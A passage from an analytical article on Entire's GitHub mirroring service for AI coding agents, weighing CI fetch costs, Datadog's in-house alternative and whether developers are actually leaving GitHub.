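Mirroring avoids most of these problems. SiliconANGLE reported in July that it takes a single step. The approval rules, automated workflows and outside contributors stay on GitHub. If the trial disappoints, the team can point its agents back at GitHub and remove Entire's access.

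A sensible trial for the shop would use one repository that many agents read and few people depend on. The team could measure how long its CI jobs spend fetching code before and after adding the mirror, and count the requests that GitHub refuses. If fetching takes ten seconds of a ten-minute job, even an instant mirror would cut the job's time by less than 2%.

Entire can also sell agent reviews for mirrored repositories, so it can earn money from teams that never leave GitHub. But mirrors also keep a team's agents from hitting GitHub's download limits, which removes one of the team's best reasons to leave. If such teams stay, Dohmke would be no closer to his aim of freeing developers from central hosts.

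Large companies can also build their own copies of their repositories. Datadog keeps GitHub as its official host but serves its CI jobs from its own system. Its engineers considered having each job clone directly from GitHub, but that would only have moved the rush of requests there and run into GitHub's limits. An ordinary cache wouldn't have helped either, because the server has to compute each response based on what the client already has. Datadog's chief executive has invested in Entire, so the company is a natural candidate to use Entire's mirrors. Its project confirms that the problem is real, but also that a customer with enough engineers may not need Entire to solve it.

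### Is anyone switching?

Entire's clearest sign of progress is the open sign-up that Cornelißen reported, which suggests that the company believes it can handle more users. Entire also uses Trails itself and has the support of two CI companies, but none of this shows how many active users, hosted projects or paying customers it has.

We can't tell from GitHub's traffic whether users are leaving either. Monthly pushes rose 4.9-fold in a year. Even if a tenth of pushes had moved to other services, reducing the increase from about 5.4-fold to 4.9-fold, the loss wouldn't be visible in the total. Complaints are easy to find, such as the Tildes user who called GitHub "too unreliable for professionals", but many people who complain about a service keep using it.

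Sign-ups will be a weak measure of demand for Entire as well, because accounts are free. The free review credit for anyone who joined on opening day runs out on 24 January 2027, and the number of teams that then pay for reviews will be better evidence. For open-source projects, the equivalent test is whether strangers send changes to a repository that exists only on Entire.
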